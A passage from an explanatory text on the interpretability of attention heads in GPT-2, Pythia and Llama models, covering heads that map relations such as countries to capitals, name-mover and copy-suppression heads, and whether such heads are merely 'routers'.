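| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
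| Object to category ("tiger" to "animal") | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Removing the 75 capital-city heads from Pythia-12B left its average accuracy on other tasks at about 0.9, but removing the comparative heads cut it from 0.92 to 0.63. The effects in Llama were smaller, perhaps because other components can take over or because the model computes some of these relations elsewhere.

A head could score high on "country to capital" without looking up capitals. If the vectors for "France", "French" and "Paris" share a direction, a head could raise the scores of all three words by copying that direction. This copying would pass the test, because the capital only had to be among the ten highest-scoring words in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and among the top 25 in Llama.

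The strongest mappings of individual heads include both copying and conversion. One head in GPT-2 XL maps "Jedi" most strongly to "lightsaber", "Jedi", "Kenobi", "droid" and "Skywalker", which looks like copying a topic. The head that maps "month" to "year" is better evidence of conversion, because "month" isn't among its top five words. Elhelo and Geva used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe such patterns, and it reported one in 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o in 80 per cent of cases about whether there was a pattern, and most of its errors were reports of patterns that weren't there.

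The same method classified all three name movers in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit as name copiers, along with 21 other heads, only six of which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. It also showed that the name movers implement many other relations. In GPT-2 Medium, many of the heads that move names also map countries to capitals and years to the following year. "Name mover" therefore describes what a head does in one kind of sentence. The same OV matrix can copy the name from the vector at "Mary" and map the vector at "France" to the country's capital.

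### Suppressing a word the model was about to repeat

Copy suppression is nearly the reverse of copying. McDougall and colleagues studied it in head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small (L10H7), one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. After "All's fair in love and", the head acts in three steps:

1. Earlier components have already promoted "love", a word from the text, as the next word.
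2. L10H7 turns that prediction into a query, which matches the key at the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head therefore chooses where to attend based on the token the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head uses the current token. To test this in the weights, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. This happened much less reliably when the query was an ordinary token representation, so the head isn't just matching similar vectors.

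They then measured how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the logit of the token it came from. They also kept only what it read from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. The measure is

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from their original values. D_kept applies when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the output. Copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1 per cent, and restricting only the attention preserved 95.2 per cent.

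That is an unusually complete account of a head on ordinary web text, but the figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues instead compared the size of the change in loss at each token, copy suppression explained only 45 per cent. Restricting output and attention in the same way also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score on this test isn't unique to copy suppression.

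L10H7 suppresses tokens closely related to the one it read, as well as exact copies. In 42 per cent of the cases examined on web text, the token it read was among the ten it suppressed most, but it suppressed another token more. In 90 per cent of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the one it read, such as "prison" when it had read "prisons". It mostly doesn't suppress common function words such as "of" and "the".

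Head L10H7 seems to correct for other heads that copy too readily. In measurements on GPT-2 Small, it reduced the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increased it.

Researchers do not yet know why copy-suppression heads form. When they remove the name movers from the indirect-object circuit, the two negative name movers account for 39 per cent of the compensation that follows. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also have copy-suppression heads, but weaker ones.

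A head of this kind could in principle lower the logit of an object tagged as removed from a box, but nobody has traced the removal tag to such a head.

### Is any fixed matrix still routing?

One could argue that all these heads are routers, since each selects positions and applies a matrix that stays the same for every text. On this view, L10H7 is a router that copies with a negative sign, and a capital-city head is a router with a more complex matrix.

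This describes the arithmetic correctly, but it also makes a head with random weights a router. If any matrix counts as routing, no finding about what a head writes could be evidence against the claim.

The claim is informative only if it limits what the matrix can do. One way to set that limit is to ask how much we need to know about a head, besides what is at the position it selects, to predict its effect. A name mover copies the names it reads, and L10H7 suppresses most words in the vocabulary when it reads them. One rule is enough for each head, and both rules apply to words we haven't tested.

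If a head really looked up capitals, knowing that it turns "France" into "Paris" wouldn't tell us what it does with "Egypt" unless we already knew Egypt's capital. A head that reduces words to their first letters follows a simple rule, but it discards the difference between "bend" and "big", so no later component could recover the word from its output alone. Calling either head a router would hide the conversion that makes it useful.

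Concept heads fit the stricter claim if the meaning is already present at the end of the word. Function-vector heads are harder to classify, because the experiments don't show whether any position represents the task before these heads read from it. Wang's shuffling test shows that the values matter, but not whether a single value already contains the task or the head has to combine several.
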